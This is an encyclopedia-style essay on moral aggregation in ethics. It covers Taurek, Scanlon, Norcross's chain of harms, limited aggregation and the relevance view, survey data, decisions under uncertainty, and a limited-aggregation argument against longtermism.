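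It is hard to say why this wrongs anybody. A ranking that always put Ben first would group him with Ann just as much as one that ignored him, yet he would have little reason to complain about it. Hirose conceded in 2013 that reasoning about the goodness of states of affairs does, in a sense, ignore separateness. But he pointed out that we could instead ask what each person would prefer if they didn't know who they were. That method could still lead to A, as the earlier calculation showed, so Fischer's objection might defeat consequentialism without making Ben any better off.

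Anyone who accepts her version also needs another explanation of why the boat should go to Ben and Cal, because they can't say that two deaths would be a worse outcome than one. Scanlon explains this by considering people one at a time. If Ben were alone on his rock, his claim would be exactly as strong as Ann's. If Cal's presence gave us no further reason to go that way, Cal could object that his life had made no difference to our decision.

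## Whether many small harms can outweigh a great one

Cal's objection concerns two deaths against one, where everyone would lose the same thing. People resist adding up losses much more strongly when the losses are unequal, as when one man would have to die so that everyone in the world could have a free latte. If the good is a sum and each latte adds a little to it, enough lattes must outweigh his life. A utilitarian can defend sparing him only by arguing that the world has too few people for their lattes to outweigh his life.

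Philosophers usually discuss such cases in terms of claims. A claim is a person's moral call on others' help, and it is stronger the more she stands to lose and the worse off she is. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, distinguishes two extreme ways of weighing claims. Under pure aggregation, enough claims, however weak, always outweigh a strong one. Under anti-aggregation, we should always satisfy the strongest single claim, no matter how many people have weaker ones.

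Giving extra weight to people who are badly off does little to stop many small harms from outweighing a great one, as an example from Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) shows. Suppose a woman of twenty will die without treatment, but with it would live in good health to eighty. Other people have an ailment so mild that it makes each of the same sixty years one-thousandth less good for them. A thousand of them together lose as much as she would. A Norwegian committee proposed tripling the weight of benefits to people with large health burdens, but this would only raise the number of people needed to match her loss to three thousand.

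### Cases against each extreme

Scanlon's best-known case against pure aggregation takes place during a World Cup match. In the version given by the online encyclopaedia Politika, a worker called Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room and is suffering very painful electric shocks. The only way to stop them is to interrupt the broadcast, which millions of people are watching, for about fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought we must help Jones, however large the audience.

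Suppose the shocks are 100,000 times as bad for Jones as missing part of the match is for a viewer. With 100,000 viewers, their total loss equals his, and with fifty million it is five hundred times as great. A utilitarian might say that decent viewers would gladly miss some football to spare a man such pain. But they may never find out why their screens went blank, in which case they only lose fifteen minutes of the match.

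Perhaps a viewer's annoyance is too slight to matter morally. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, notes that many people think this about very minor pains, and that if they are right, any number of such pains would still add up to zero. But slight annoyances do seem to count when nothing more serious is at stake. If Jones only wanted a quieter room, we would leave the broadcast on for the viewers' sake.

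Parfit also suggests that we may want to help someone in Jones's position because he would be the worst off, not because his loss is the largest. He asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from blindness rather than save any number of blind people from arthritis. If blindness is much worse, the one person has the most to lose, but he wouldn't be worse off than the others, since anyone we don't help will end up with both conditions. If we would help the others when there are enough of them, the size of Jones's loss can't be our only reason for wanting to help him.

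Anti-aggregation leads to the right answer about Jones but goes badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose we can save one person from death or a million people from paralysis. Death is worse than paralysis, so an anti-aggregationist must save the one. She must do the same if the million would lose their sight and hearing as well, as long as each of them would be slightly better off than dead. According to Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-consequentialist Aggregation*, most non-consequentialists think we may let one person die to prevent many cases of paraplegia, although they refuse to let anyone die to cure headaches. (Much recent work tries to find a consistent position between the extremes.)

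### Taurek's coin

Anti-aggregation also leaves open what to do when the strongest claims on each side are equal. In Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), someone owns a supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think the owner should save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and would do the same with fifty people in place of the five.

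Taurek's main argument starts from a case in which the drug belongs to David. Few people think David must give up his life for five strangers. Taurek then supposes that he owns the drug himself, and that he knows and likes David. He thinks he may save David, just as David could save himself. But merely liking David couldn't cancel a real obligation to save the five. If Taurek had signed a contract to give them the drug, nobody would think he could break it because he preferred David. He concludes that there was no obligation to save the five in the first place.

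People who would save the five say that five deaths would be a worse outcome than David's. Taurek imagines David asking, "Worse for whom?" The outcome would be worse for each of the five but better for David, and Taurek doesn't understand what it would mean for an outcome to be worse without being worse for somebody. If a burning house held five objects in one room and one in another, all equally valuable, he would save the five because together they are worth more to him. But he cares about people because of what their losses mean to them, and none of the five loses more because four others die too.

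Otsuka warns against dismissing this conclusion as outlandish, because it comes from a widely shared unease about combining different people's claims, which also underlies the objection about the separateness of persons. But Taurek's argument also relies on a less common assumption, that if David may put his own life first, anyone else may put David's life first too.

Parfit rejects Taurek's assumption that if a person may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, a bystander may make the same choice for him. Most of us think the person may do this because it is *his* arm. That reason doesn't allow a bystander, who could save either without any loss to himself, to save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life. Taurek accepts that the bystander may do this, which is so hard to believe that it counts heavily against his assumption. It also means that he is not an anti-aggregationist,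 since he sometimes allows people to pass over the strongest claim.

Parfit also replies to the doubt that different people's suffering can be added up. We can understand the thought that fifty headaches might together be worse for one person than a migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering, and the "sum" of suffering means the same thing in both cases. Anyone who insists that only what a single person feels can count should explain why it needn't also be felt at a single time. Requiring that too would make a year of pain no worse than a second of it.

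Taurek says that tossing a coin shows equal concern for everyone. Parfit thinks equal concern leads to saving the five: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He grants that there is some reason to give David a chance. There would also be some reason to toss a coin between saving one person's life and saving another's arm, but hardly anyone thinks it would be enough to justify doing so.

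In a footnote, Taurek mentions a further difficulty that arises in cases like that of Ann, Ben and Cal when we could also save Ben without Cal. He can resist the earlier argument for saving the pair by denying that saving Ann and saving Ben are equally good, and claiming only that he has no reason to prefer either. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that his position still leads to inconsistent choices.

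### The extra person

When a rescuer can save either Ann alone or both Ben and Cal, Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argue for saving the two without adding up claims. Ann's claim and Ben's balance each other, and Cal's breaks the tie. Otherwise, Cal could object that his life made no difference to the rescuer's choice.

Ann can't say that we ignored her, because her claim balanced Ben's. If she had been safe, we wouldn't have had a tie to consider.

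Critics reply that this argument still adds claims together. Cal's claim is no stronger than Ann's, and if he were alone on his rock, we would have no more reason to go to him than to her. He takes priority only because Ben is there too, so the two claims together seem to defeat hers. A defender might compare the argument to a pair of scales, which can show which side is heavier without anyone calculating a total. But scales tip because the weights on one side press down together, so the comparison seems to help the critics.

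Giving Cal's life some weight also may not require letting it break the tie. Doggett, in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments against Taurek*, asks what it is for someone not to make a difference. If we draw one of the three names at random and row to that person's rock, Cal's presence cuts Ann's chance of rescue from a half to a third. He has then made a difference, yet we may still save one person and leave two. The argument requires the stronger claim that an extra person must break the tie.

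Not every added benefit should decide whom we save. Curing the sore throat of someone on Ben's rock would be a poor reason to let Ann die. Tomlin notes that Kamm uses a case like this to argue that some benefits are too small to count when lives are at stake.

Even if the argument succeeds, it makes numbers count only when claims are equal. One person's claim to avoid paralysis is weaker than another's claim to avoid death, so the two don't tie, and a second case of paralysis can't act as a tie-breaker. An anti-aggregationist who accepts the argument can save five lives rather than one, but she must still let a million people be paralysed to prevent one death. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, tries to justify some trade-offs between unequal harms while still reasoning about individuals.

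### From a death to a headache in small steps

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends pure aggregation by building a chain of harms between death and a mild headache. Here is a version in which each harm is somewhat milder than the last but affects ten times as many people:

| Harm | People affected |
|---|---|
| Death | 1 |
| Paralysis from the waist down | 10 |
| Loss of a leg | 100 |
| A permanent limp | 1,000 |
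| A broken leg | 10,000 |
| A badly sprained ankle | 100,000 |
| A mildly sprained ankle | 1,000,000 |
| A mild headache | 10,000,000 |

Each row seems worse than the one above it. "Worse than" also seems to be transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. It follows that ten million mild headaches are worse than a death. Norcross needs only the claim that, for each harm in the chain, some number of the next milder harm would be worse, whether or not that number is ten.

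A critic can reject one of the steps. She might say that no number of lesser harms could be worse than one death. Norcross replies that she would then have to prefer the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe to a single death. Rejecting a step between two lesser harms seems even less plausible, since it would mean, for example, that one broken leg is worse than any number of bad sprains.

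Alternatively, she can accept every step and deny that "worse than" is transitive. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley with three cars. If all three go left, they will kill one person. If they go down the middle, a million people will break a leg, and if they go right, ten billion will have a mild headache. If the driver does nothing, one car will go down each track, and all three harms will happen. Suppose a million broken legs are worse than a death, ten billion headaches are worse than the broken legs, and a death is worse than the headaches. Whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better, so if he must always do what is best, he can't act rightly.

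Some philosophers have tried to show independently that transitivity fails. Warren Quinn described a man wearing a device that gives him a constant electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. The man gets $10,000 each time he moves up a setting, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. He seems better off after every move, but at 1,000 he is in such agony that he would give back all the money to return to 0. Norcross answers that the moves can't all be harmless. Since the man is screaming at 1,000 but wasn't at 0, some of the moves must make a difference, even if he can't tell which.

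A death and a mass of headaches might instead be incomparable, so that neither is worse and they aren't equally bad. Norcross thinks this won't help a consequentialist. If an act is right only when it is at least as good as every alternative, it would be wrong to let the person die and also wrong to let the headaches continue. If an act is right whenever no alternative is better, both would be permissible. Neither result supports the ordinary judgement that we must save the life.

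A critic who isn't a consequentialist can answer the argument more easily. As Parfit points out, she can accept the chain's ranking of outcomes but deny that it determines whom we should help.

The size of the numbers is also a problem. Smaller steps make each comparison easier to accept, but they make the chain longer. With twenty steps, the last row would contain $10^{20}$ people, more than ten billion times the population of the world. Few of us can reliably judge how bad that many headaches would be, which weakens the intuition that they couldn't outweigh a death. Numbers this large also mean that the argument may have little to do with any choice we could face.

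### Speed limits

Norcross's other argument is about a choice that societies do face. If the United States had a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour, fewer people would very probably die on the roads. The main drawback would be inconvenience to many drivers. Most people don't think the country is obliged to introduce this limit, so they seem to accept that enough convenience can outweigh some deaths. For anyone who would support a limit of 50, the same question arises about a limit of 30, or a ban on private cars.

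He looks for a difference between this and letting someone die to cure headaches. Nobody knows in advance who will die on the roads, but that can hardly be the difference. A law ordering the execution of two citizens would be just as bad if officials drew the names after it passed instead of before.

Saying that a high speed limit merely lets people die doesn't help either. Norcross imagines Fred, who is carrying the only cure for an outbreak of mild headaches in the next town and hurrying to catch a train there. He passes a baby drowning in a pond and will miss the train if he stops. If Fred walks on, he won't have killed anyone, but abandoning the baby seems no more acceptable than killing someone to cure the headaches.

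A more promising difference is that each driver gains from accepting a small risk. Suppose a higher speed limit saves each of ten million drivers twenty hours a year and adds one in a million to each driver's yearly risk of death. About ten of them will die each year because of it. But for someone with forty years left to live, each year's extra risk takes away about twenty minutes of life on average, far less than the twenty hours she saves. Each driver can accept the higher limit for her own sake, without adding up the benefits to others. Jones, by contrast, gets nothing from the match that could make it worth risking the shocks.

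Norcross replies that some of the victims don't gain, including pedestrians, children who had no say in how they travelled, and people who never go near a car but die from the extra pollution. He adds that we would still object to killing someone to stop the headaches even if she had one too and we cured hers first.

That last reply misses the point about risk. Driving is worth the risk to a driver when she sets out, but curing a woman's headache and then killing her is terrible for her. A closer comparison would be a headache pill that kills one in a billion of its users. Many of us would take the pill, and if a billion people did, we could expect about one to die so that the others could be rid of their headaches. We can approve of this without thinking it right to leave Jones in the transmitter room.

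The risk to pedestrians and children is harder to justify. Some of them benefit indirectly, because ambulances and food deliveries also use fast roads. But a few, like Jeb, the Amish farmer killed by debris from a plane, get almost nothing in return for the risk. Someone who rejects pure aggregation must either find another justification for imposing the risk on these people or accept that our roads are too fast.

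### What people say in surveys

In 1990 the US state of Oregon ranked treatments for its public health programme by how much health each would produce per dollar. Capping teeth ranked above treating otherwise fatal appendicitis. The public was outraged, and the state abandoned the ranking. In *Balancing small against large burdens*, Voorhoeve (2018) suggests that many people reject the idea that enough small benefits can outweigh a life, and he reviews the few surveys on the question. He and Luptakova later ran a better survey in Britain.

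The table shows how many people in three of these surveys said that no number of cases of the lesser harm would be enough to outweigh the greater one:

| Participants | Greater harm | Lesser harm | No number is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 university students | 10 deaths | A cyst on the hand | 40.5% |
| 42 university students | 10 deaths | A benign tumour causing severe headaches | 4.8% |
| 827 Americans | 10 cases of quadriplegia | Paralysis of one foot | 40% |
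| 827 Americans | 10 cases of quadriplegia | Paraplegia | 7% |
| 389 British adults | 100 deaths | A mild nail disease | 71% |
| 389 British adults | 100 deaths | Paraplegia | 13% |

The American survey only went up to a million people. When the researchers asked respondents who still hadn't switched whether any number of people in the world would be enough, 59 per cent said no.

Neither extreme has much support in the British survey. Only 12 per cent of participants answered both questions as a pure aggregationist would, and another 12 per cent always put saving lives first. A third let enough cases of paraplegia outweigh the deaths, but no number of nail cases. The remaining 44 per cent fitted none of these positions, mostly because they didn't put preventing the deaths first even when the numbers on each side were equal. For instance, 29 per cent gave the same priority to curing 100 people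 of paraplegia as to curing 100 of a fatal disease that they had rated as clearly worse. Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that some of them may think somewhat like Taurek, who would let a bystander spare one stranger a serious injury instead of saving another's life. Others may have disliked having to choose.

A defender of pure aggregation could say that people are bad at imagining large numbers, so perhaps each extra person cured seems to matter a little less than the one before. Voorhoeve points out that this would explain the answers only if the felt value of curing nail disease levelled off below the value of saving 100 lives, however many people had the disease. Research on how untrained people picture numbers suggests a roughly logarithmic scale, and logarithms grow slowly but have no upper limit. He thinks people may instead be imagining themselves in one person's place at a time,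 and finding it indecently selfish to put a minor ailment before a stranger's life.

The wording of the question also matters. In the American research, people were much more likely to say no number was enough when asked which group to cure than when asked which cures would produce the greater benefit. Someone who answers this way may agree with Norcross that enough headaches are worse than a death and still think we should save the life.

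## Limited aggregation and its puzzles

Many of us would stop the World Cup broadcast to help Jones, however many people were watching, and would also let one person die to save a million from paralysis. Limited aggregation is meant to justify both choices. On this view, we may add up weaker claims against a stronger one only when they are close enough to it in strength. The view is easy to apply when there are two groups and everyone within each group stands to lose the same thing. Most of the recent debate is about whether it makes sense in any other case.

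### Counting only the relevant claims

Scanlon suggested that numbers matter only when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one, so philosophers also call this the relevance view. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defended a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which has five steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
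2. Claims compete when we can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 1,000, a claim against paralysis 200, and a claim against a mild headache 0.01. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. When one person's claim to be saved from death competes with several claims against paralysis, every claim is relevant. Six people facing paralysis have claims totalling 1,200, which is more than 1,000, so we should help them and let the one person die.

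When the death competes with headaches, step 4 removes the headaches before we add anything up. A pure aggregationist would let the person die once there were more than 100,000 headaches, but on Voorhoeve's principle we should save the life even if there were billions. The cut-off needn't be so abrupt. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, mentions Alec Walen's proposal that a claim's weight should shrink gradually to zero as the gap widens.

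Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64 per cent took the middle position that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a young adult's life but no number of headaches could. Only 4 per cent said that enough of either could. Voorhoeve admits that people interested in the question were probably overrepresented. The middle position had much less support in the later British survey.

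### Why a headache might not count

Kamm thinks it would be disrespectful to someone who might die if we let another person's sore throat influence our choice. This appeal to respect doesn't settle which harms are relevant, however. According to Tomlin, Kamm thinks we could show disrespect to a dying person by attending instead to people who face paraplegia, but not quadriplegia. But Voorhoeve counts paraplegia as relevant.

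Voorhoeve bases his test for which claims count on how far a person may favour himself. If a man will become paraplegic unless he spends his savings on treatment, he may treat himself even if the same money would cure a stranger's terminal illness, though it would be admirable to save the stranger. We can therefore sympathise with his wish to put his own claim first, so claims like his count against a claim to life. If he faced only a headache, he would have to save the stranger, so headaches don't count.

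This is much like Scheffler's prerogative. If people may multiply their own losses by $M$, then a claim of strength $c$ is relevant to a stronger claim $s$ when

$$M \times c \;\geq\; s.$$

The cut-off of one tenth corresponds to an $M$ of 10. Oddly, the more morality lets people favour themselves, the more kinds of minor harm can combine to outweigh a stranger's life. For someone who rejects the prerogative altogether, as Kagan does, the test makes every weaker claim irrelevant.

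John Halstead objects that the test compares a headache with a death one to one, which is appropriate only if we have already decided not to aggregate. Voorhoeve replies that he is assuming, not trying to prove, that comparing people one at a time has some merit, and that adding up their claims does too. He argues that departing from the first approach for the sake of the second is especially bad when even the person with the weaker claim ought to put the stronger one first. This is a reasonable compromise for someone drawn to both approaches, but it gives a pure aggregationist little reason to change her mind.

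Daniel Hausman makes the more practical objection that public health systems treat many minor ailments, and hardly anyone complains that they should spend all the money on deadly diseases. Voorhoeve answers that a few untreated colds turn into dangerous lung infections, so treating colds can prevent serious harm. People may also be willing to pay more for a health system that treats their minor ailments, in which case treating them takes nothing from dying patients. Oregon's programme was different because most of its funding came from people who did not use it. Covering tooth caps was therefore unlikely to bring in more money and would have left less for dying patients, which would explain the public outrage.

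### Relevant to which claim?

The claims within a real group differ in strength, since even people with the same illness suffer from it to different degrees. Tomlin argues that this reveals an ambiguity in step 4, which he calls the anchoring problem. A claim has to be strong enough compared with some other claim, but the principle doesn't make clear which one.

Perhaps we should compare each claim with the strongest claim in the opposing group, a rule Tomlin calls Anchor by Competition. To see what can go wrong, suppose a claim against death has a strength of 99, one against severe impairment 10, and one against mild impairment 1.1. With the cut-off at a tenth, mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, and severe impairment is relevant to death, but mild impairment isn't relevant to death.

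| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 person facing death | 10 people facing severe impairment |
| Relevant total | 99 | 100 |
| Then we add | 10 people facing mild impairment | 10 people facing mild impairment |
| Relevant total | 110 | 100 |

Suppose Group A includes someone who is dying, while the worst-off people in Group B face severe impairment. At first, we should save Group B. But if ten people with identical mild claims then join each group, we should save Group A instead. The newcomers in Group A count because their strongest opponents face severe impairment, whereas those in Group B don't count because they are competing with someone who is dying.

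Although the answer changes only because the first choice was so close, this is a serious fault, since equal claims ought to count equally. The problem gets worse if one person facing mild impairment joins Group A and a billion such people join Group B. The one newcomer raises Group A's total to 100.1, while the billion add nothing to Group B's, so we should switch to Group A. Appealing to respect doesn't help, because we were already willing to let the dying person die to help the ten, and doing so has not become more disrespectful.

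Alternatively, we could compare every claim with the strongest claim in either group, a rule Tomlin calls Anchor by Strength. Equal claims then always count equally. But suppose a lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment. The mild claims total 110 and the severe claims 100, so the crew sets off towards the larger group. On the way, they learn that someone in that group is also dying. This makes all the mild claims irrelevant, leaving one death at 99 against severe impairments totalling 100, so the crew should turn round. It's hard to believe that finding one more person to save, with the strongest claim of all, could be a reason to save the other group instead.

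Tomlin considers two more complicated rules and finds that they also make a group less worth saving when someone joins it. He fears that no rule can both avoid this and treat equal claims equally. Mann defends Anchor by Competition against him in *The relevance view*, and she still considers the relevance view coherent in a summary of her thesis (Mann 2026).

### Joining the winners and the losers

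In 2018 Joe Horton argued that every form of limited aggregation faces a fatal dilemma. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2025), gives a version of the dilemma with four harms: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. He assumes that two claims against any of these harms exactly match one claim against the next worse harm, and that a claim is relevant to claims up to two levels above it. So four lost limbs match a death, and four lost fingers match a case of paraplegia, but no number of lost fingers counts against a death.

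| Choice | One side | Other side | Save |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A: 1 death | B: 5 lost limbs | B |
| C or D | C: 100 cases of paraplegia | D: 1,000 lost fingers | D |
| A and C, or B and D | 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | A and C |

The last line is surprising because we should save the two groups that lost when we considered them separately. Suppose a hospital can treat either a dying man in one ward or a thousand people in another who will each lose a finger. It should treat the man. Then a hundred people facing paraplegia join his ward, and five people who will each lose a limb join the other. His ward has gained more people, and each of them has more to lose, so it would be absurd to switch to the other ward. But the two wards now contain the groups in the last line.

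Some versions of limited aggregation do switch. They first compare the five limbs with the man's life, and the limbs outweigh it. Because the fingers are then no longer weighed against a claim to be saved from death, they outweigh the paraplegia. Hart agrees with Horton that this is unacceptable and thinks we should abandon any version that allows it.

He also shows that no version can avoid the surprise altogether. We could instead compare A with D, and C with B. The life beats the fingers and the paraplegia beats the limbs, so A and C now win. Whichever side we save when the groups are joined, that side loses both times under one way of splitting the choice.

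Hart replies that we shouldn't expect options that win separate comparisons to win when they are combined. One bookend is worth more if you have the other, and a football team with the better player in every position can still lose to a team whose players understand one another. Limited aggregation already implies that claims interact, since a finger counts against a limb but not when someone's life is at stake. When the groups are combined, the fingers must be weighed against the man's life, and the limbs against the paraplegia.

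To explain why the answer changes, Hart proposes a rule called Match by Closeness, which says that, where possible, we should match each claim with the relevant claims on the other side that are closest to it in strength. The claim to be saved from losing a limb is closer in strength to a claim to be saved from paraplegia than to a claim to be saved from death, so we match the five limbs with some of the hundred cases of paraplegia. Nothing is then left to outweigh the man's life, since the fingers can't count against it. Hart thinks this treats people with more respect, because we can tell someone who will lose a limb that we were preventing paraplegia.

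This rule also handles the ten mild claims that Tomlin adds to each side, which is an improvement on either way of anchoring. The added claims match one another exactly and cancel out, so we should still save Group B.

Horton had anticipated a defence of this kind. He imagines one pair of buttons that save A or B and another pair that save C or D. If your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, it seems you should press B and then D, but with slightly longer arms you could press A and C together. Nobody's life should depend on the length of your arms. Hart answers that what matters is whether pressing one button limits what you can do with the others, not whether you press them together. If saving B makes it impossible to save C, and saving D makes it impossible to save A, there is only one choice to make, and you should save A and C.

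This gets rid of the arms but leaves a similar problem. Suppose a hospital director can fund each group separately. According to Hart, she should save B and D, and the man dies. If a budget rule forces her to fund either A and C or B and D, she should save A and C, and he lives. So the man dies because the director had more options, even though she took neither of the new ones and could still have saved A and C. Hart's football example is different because players do better or worse depending on their teammates, while nobody in the hospital becomes more or less ill when the budget rule changes.

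Hart has shown that limited aggregation is not simply incoherent, because its supporters never had good reason to think that the right answers to the parts of a choice determine the right answer to the whole. But the man could reasonably complain about a principle that makes his life depend on how an administrator groups the patients.

Horton later pressed similar objections using risks and series of decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, argues that risk isn't essential to these objections and that they rely on doubtful principles about how choices made at different times should fit together. Wu thinks these principles would also conflict with the ordinary permission to favour oneself.

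### Three groups at once

The pattern behind the hospital's problem also appears with three groups. In an example of Mann's, you can save one person from an early death, 100 people from serious injury, or a million people from headaches. She assumes that the 100 injuries outweigh the death, that the headaches outweigh the injuries, and that headaches are irrelevant to a death. So for each group you could save, there is another you should save instead: the 100 over the one, the million over the 100, and the one over the million.

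This claim is only about whom we should help, so it is less damaging than claiming that "worse than" is circular. Tomlin points out that even a utilitarian can have preferences like this. Suppose she has to give a prize to one of three candidates. Everyone else would be happiest if Alice won, then Bella, then Clare, but Clare would be heartbroken to lose to Alice in particular. The utilitarian should choose Alice over Bella, Bella over Clare, and Clare over Alice.

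If all three groups need help, you still have to choose which to help. Voorhoeve compares each claim with the strongest competing claim among all the options. The possible death makes the headaches irrelevant, so you should treat the 100 injuries. But if it becomes impossible to save the dying person, on this view you should cure the headaches instead. This seems strange, because you weren't going to save the dying person anyway.

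Voorhoeve replies that promises can work in the same way. Suppose a woman has a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker. She doesn't have to, and she prefers to live alone. Then a friend asks to stay, and she once promised to put him up. She may not break her promise just to keep her privacy, but she may break it to help the asylum seeker. Since she will lose her privacy anyway, she takes in the asylum seeker. Her friend's request changes what she does even though she turns it down.

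The example shows that an option we reject can affect which of the others we may choose. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, still thinks that Voorhoeve fails to solve the problems that come from choosing in a circle. Mann raises a further difficulty with another set of options:

| Option | People helped |
|---|---|
| 1 | One person saved from death |
| 2 | 1,000 people saved from serious injury |
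| 3 | 999 people saved from serious injury and 1,000,000 from headaches |

Option 3 beats each of the others in a pairwise comparison. Its 999 injuries alone outweigh the death, and its million headaches easily outweigh the one extra injury in option 2. But on Voorhoeve's principle, the headaches don't count when someone's life is at stake, so we should choose option 2.

Mann seems right to reject this. It would be disrespectful to count headaches against a person's life, but here they only help us choose between two options that both leave that person to die. Mann concludes that a claim can be relevant to one alternative and not to another. Comparing pairs of options then won't settle cases like her first example, where every option loses to some other, so she needs a new way to choose.

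### Other ways to limit adding up

A fixed line between serious and minor claims would prevent these circles. A claim might count as serious if it concerns something everyone needs for a good life, such as being able to walk or think clearly. Serious claims would add up against one another, however much they differed in strength, and no number of minor claims would outweigh a serious one. A claim's seriousness wouldn't depend on the other claims, so adding a dying person to a group could never make the group less worth saving.

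However, the line would have to fall somewhere on Norcross's chain of harms. If a badly sprained ankle were just serious enough and a mildly sprained one were not, we would have to prevent one bad sprain rather than any number of mild ones. Defenders can say that this seemingly small step crosses an important boundary, because only the worse sprain stops people from getting about. But walking gets harder by degrees, and it's difficult to see why a difference of one degree should matter so much.

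A single line between serious and minor harms also can't reproduce the judgements that made limited aggregation attractive. If losing a finger is serious, enough lost fingers outweigh a death. If it is minor, no number of lost fingers outweighs one lost limb. Someone who wants to count lost fingers against a lost limb but not against a death has to compare claims with each other, which leads to the circles. Mann doubts that a view with a fixed line is a version of the relevance view.

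In his book *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer tries to limit aggregation by distinguishing requiring reasons, which help to make an act required, from permitting reasons, which help to make it permissible without helping to make it required. For example, if you would lose your arms by rescuing a child, that loss can permit you not to rescue her without making it wrong to rescue her. Pummer holds that permitting reasons are individualist, meaning that they don't add up across people. If so, a million headaches can't combine to permit us to let someone die, since no single headache would permit it.

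However, he also needs to limit how far requiring reasons add up, because otherwise enough headaches might *require* us to let the person die. A commentary, *Aggregation and Permitting Reasons* (2025), argues that fitting the two parts together is a bigger task than Pummer suggests. It calls individualist permitting reasons interesting and potentially very useful, but concludes that Pummer hasn't yet shown them to be plausible. A defender would have to explain why the interests of many people can combine to require an act but not to permit one.

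### When nobody knows who will be helped

Rescuers rarely know exactly what their efforts will achieve. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, imagines a ship's captain carrying medicine through fog. On island A, one person will die without it. On island B, 1,000 people will each lose an arm, and on island C, a million people will each lose a finger. The captain knows that the ship is near one island and can reach one other, but can't see which they are. Three positions are equally likely:

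| Nearer island | Farther island | Limited aggregation favours |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B, because 1,000 arms outweigh one life |
| B | C | C, because a million fingers outweigh 1,000 arms |
| C | A | A, because fingers are irrelevant to a life |

In every position the captain should go to the farther island. But this is a bad plan for each islander. Every island has a one-in-three chance of being the nearer one and the same chance of being the farther one, so going to the nearer island gives each person the same chance of rescue without the stress of waiting. If the islanders could vote, they would all want a captain who went to the nearer island.

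A pure aggregationist avoids this puzzle because she would head for C whenever she could reach it, near or far. A limited aggregationist has to decide when to apply the test of relevance. On an *ex ante* version, she works out how much each person can expect to gain from each plan and then compares those expected gains, so the captain should go to the nearer island. On an *ex post* version, she works out which claims would be relevant in each possible situation and then averages the results, so the captain should go to the farther one. The ex ante answer seems better here, since it's hard to justify a plan to the islanders when they all have reason to reject it.

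Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, gives other reasons to doubt the ex post version. Anne is trapped in a mine, and we can either rescue her or spend the money on curing sore throats. If we knew she was alive, we should save her, however many sore throats there were. But suppose there is one chance in a thousand that she is already dead. If she is, she has no claim, so the sore throats count.

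Suppose Anne's claim has a strength of 1,000 and each sore throat has a strength of 0.01. Allowing for the probabilities, her claim is worth 999 and each sore throat 0.00001. A hundred million sore throats then add up to 1,000, which outweighs her claim, so we should leave her in the mine. Since rescuers can never be certain of success, limited aggregation would hardly ever protect anyone.

We could avoid this by making the sore throats irrelevant whenever Anne *might* be alive. But then even a tiny chance of finding her would take priority over relieving chronic pain in any number of people, which is also absurd.

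It seems more sensible to reduce each claim by its probability before deciding which ones are relevant. Steuwer tests this on a sinking ship with 10,000 people aboard. There is a 50 per cent chance that exactly one of them is still alive, and otherwise all are dead, but nobody knows who the survivor would be. Each person's chance of being alive is one in 20,000, so if a claim to life has a strength of 1,000, each claim shrinks to 0.05. Those claims become irrelevant if we could instead give other people a small benefit worth 1 each. If we knew who the possible survivor was, that person's claim would be worth 500, and the small benefits would be irrelevant instead.

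Steuwer concludes that these failures strengthen the case for the ex ante version. But that version reduces each passenger's claim to almost nothing, so it also implies that we should abandon the ship. Its defenders have to accept that whether we know whom we are saving can matter a great deal.

### Small risks and the far future

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses limited aggregation against longtermism, the view that we should give priority to improving the very long-run future. In her example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for an operation that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. Or he can fund research into the security of artificial intelligence, which would lower the risk of a catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from ten in ten million to five in ten million. On average, the research would save

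$$100{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{5}{10{,}000{,}000} = 50$$

lives, five times as many as the operation.

Curran argues that Arthur should save the ten. Each person in the country would gain only a minute reduction in risk. Their claims are relevant under Voorhoeve's test only if someone could refuse to run such a small risk to save another person's life. Curran compares running this risk to crossing a fairly dangerous road to help a choking child. Most of us think a passer-by should cross, despite the small chance of being hit by a car.

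The ex post version doesn't favour the research. It would if each person faced a separate risk, because 50 deaths outweigh ten. But either the catastrophe kills all 100 million people or nobody dies, so the research will almost certainly make no difference to whether anyone lives. Arthur therefore can't tell the patients that he let them die to save 50 others. Curran thinks the same applies to most attempts to influence the far future, because we can rarely change it with much confidence. Such attempts might do the most good in expectation, but in Curran's view it would still be wrong to choose them over saving people now.

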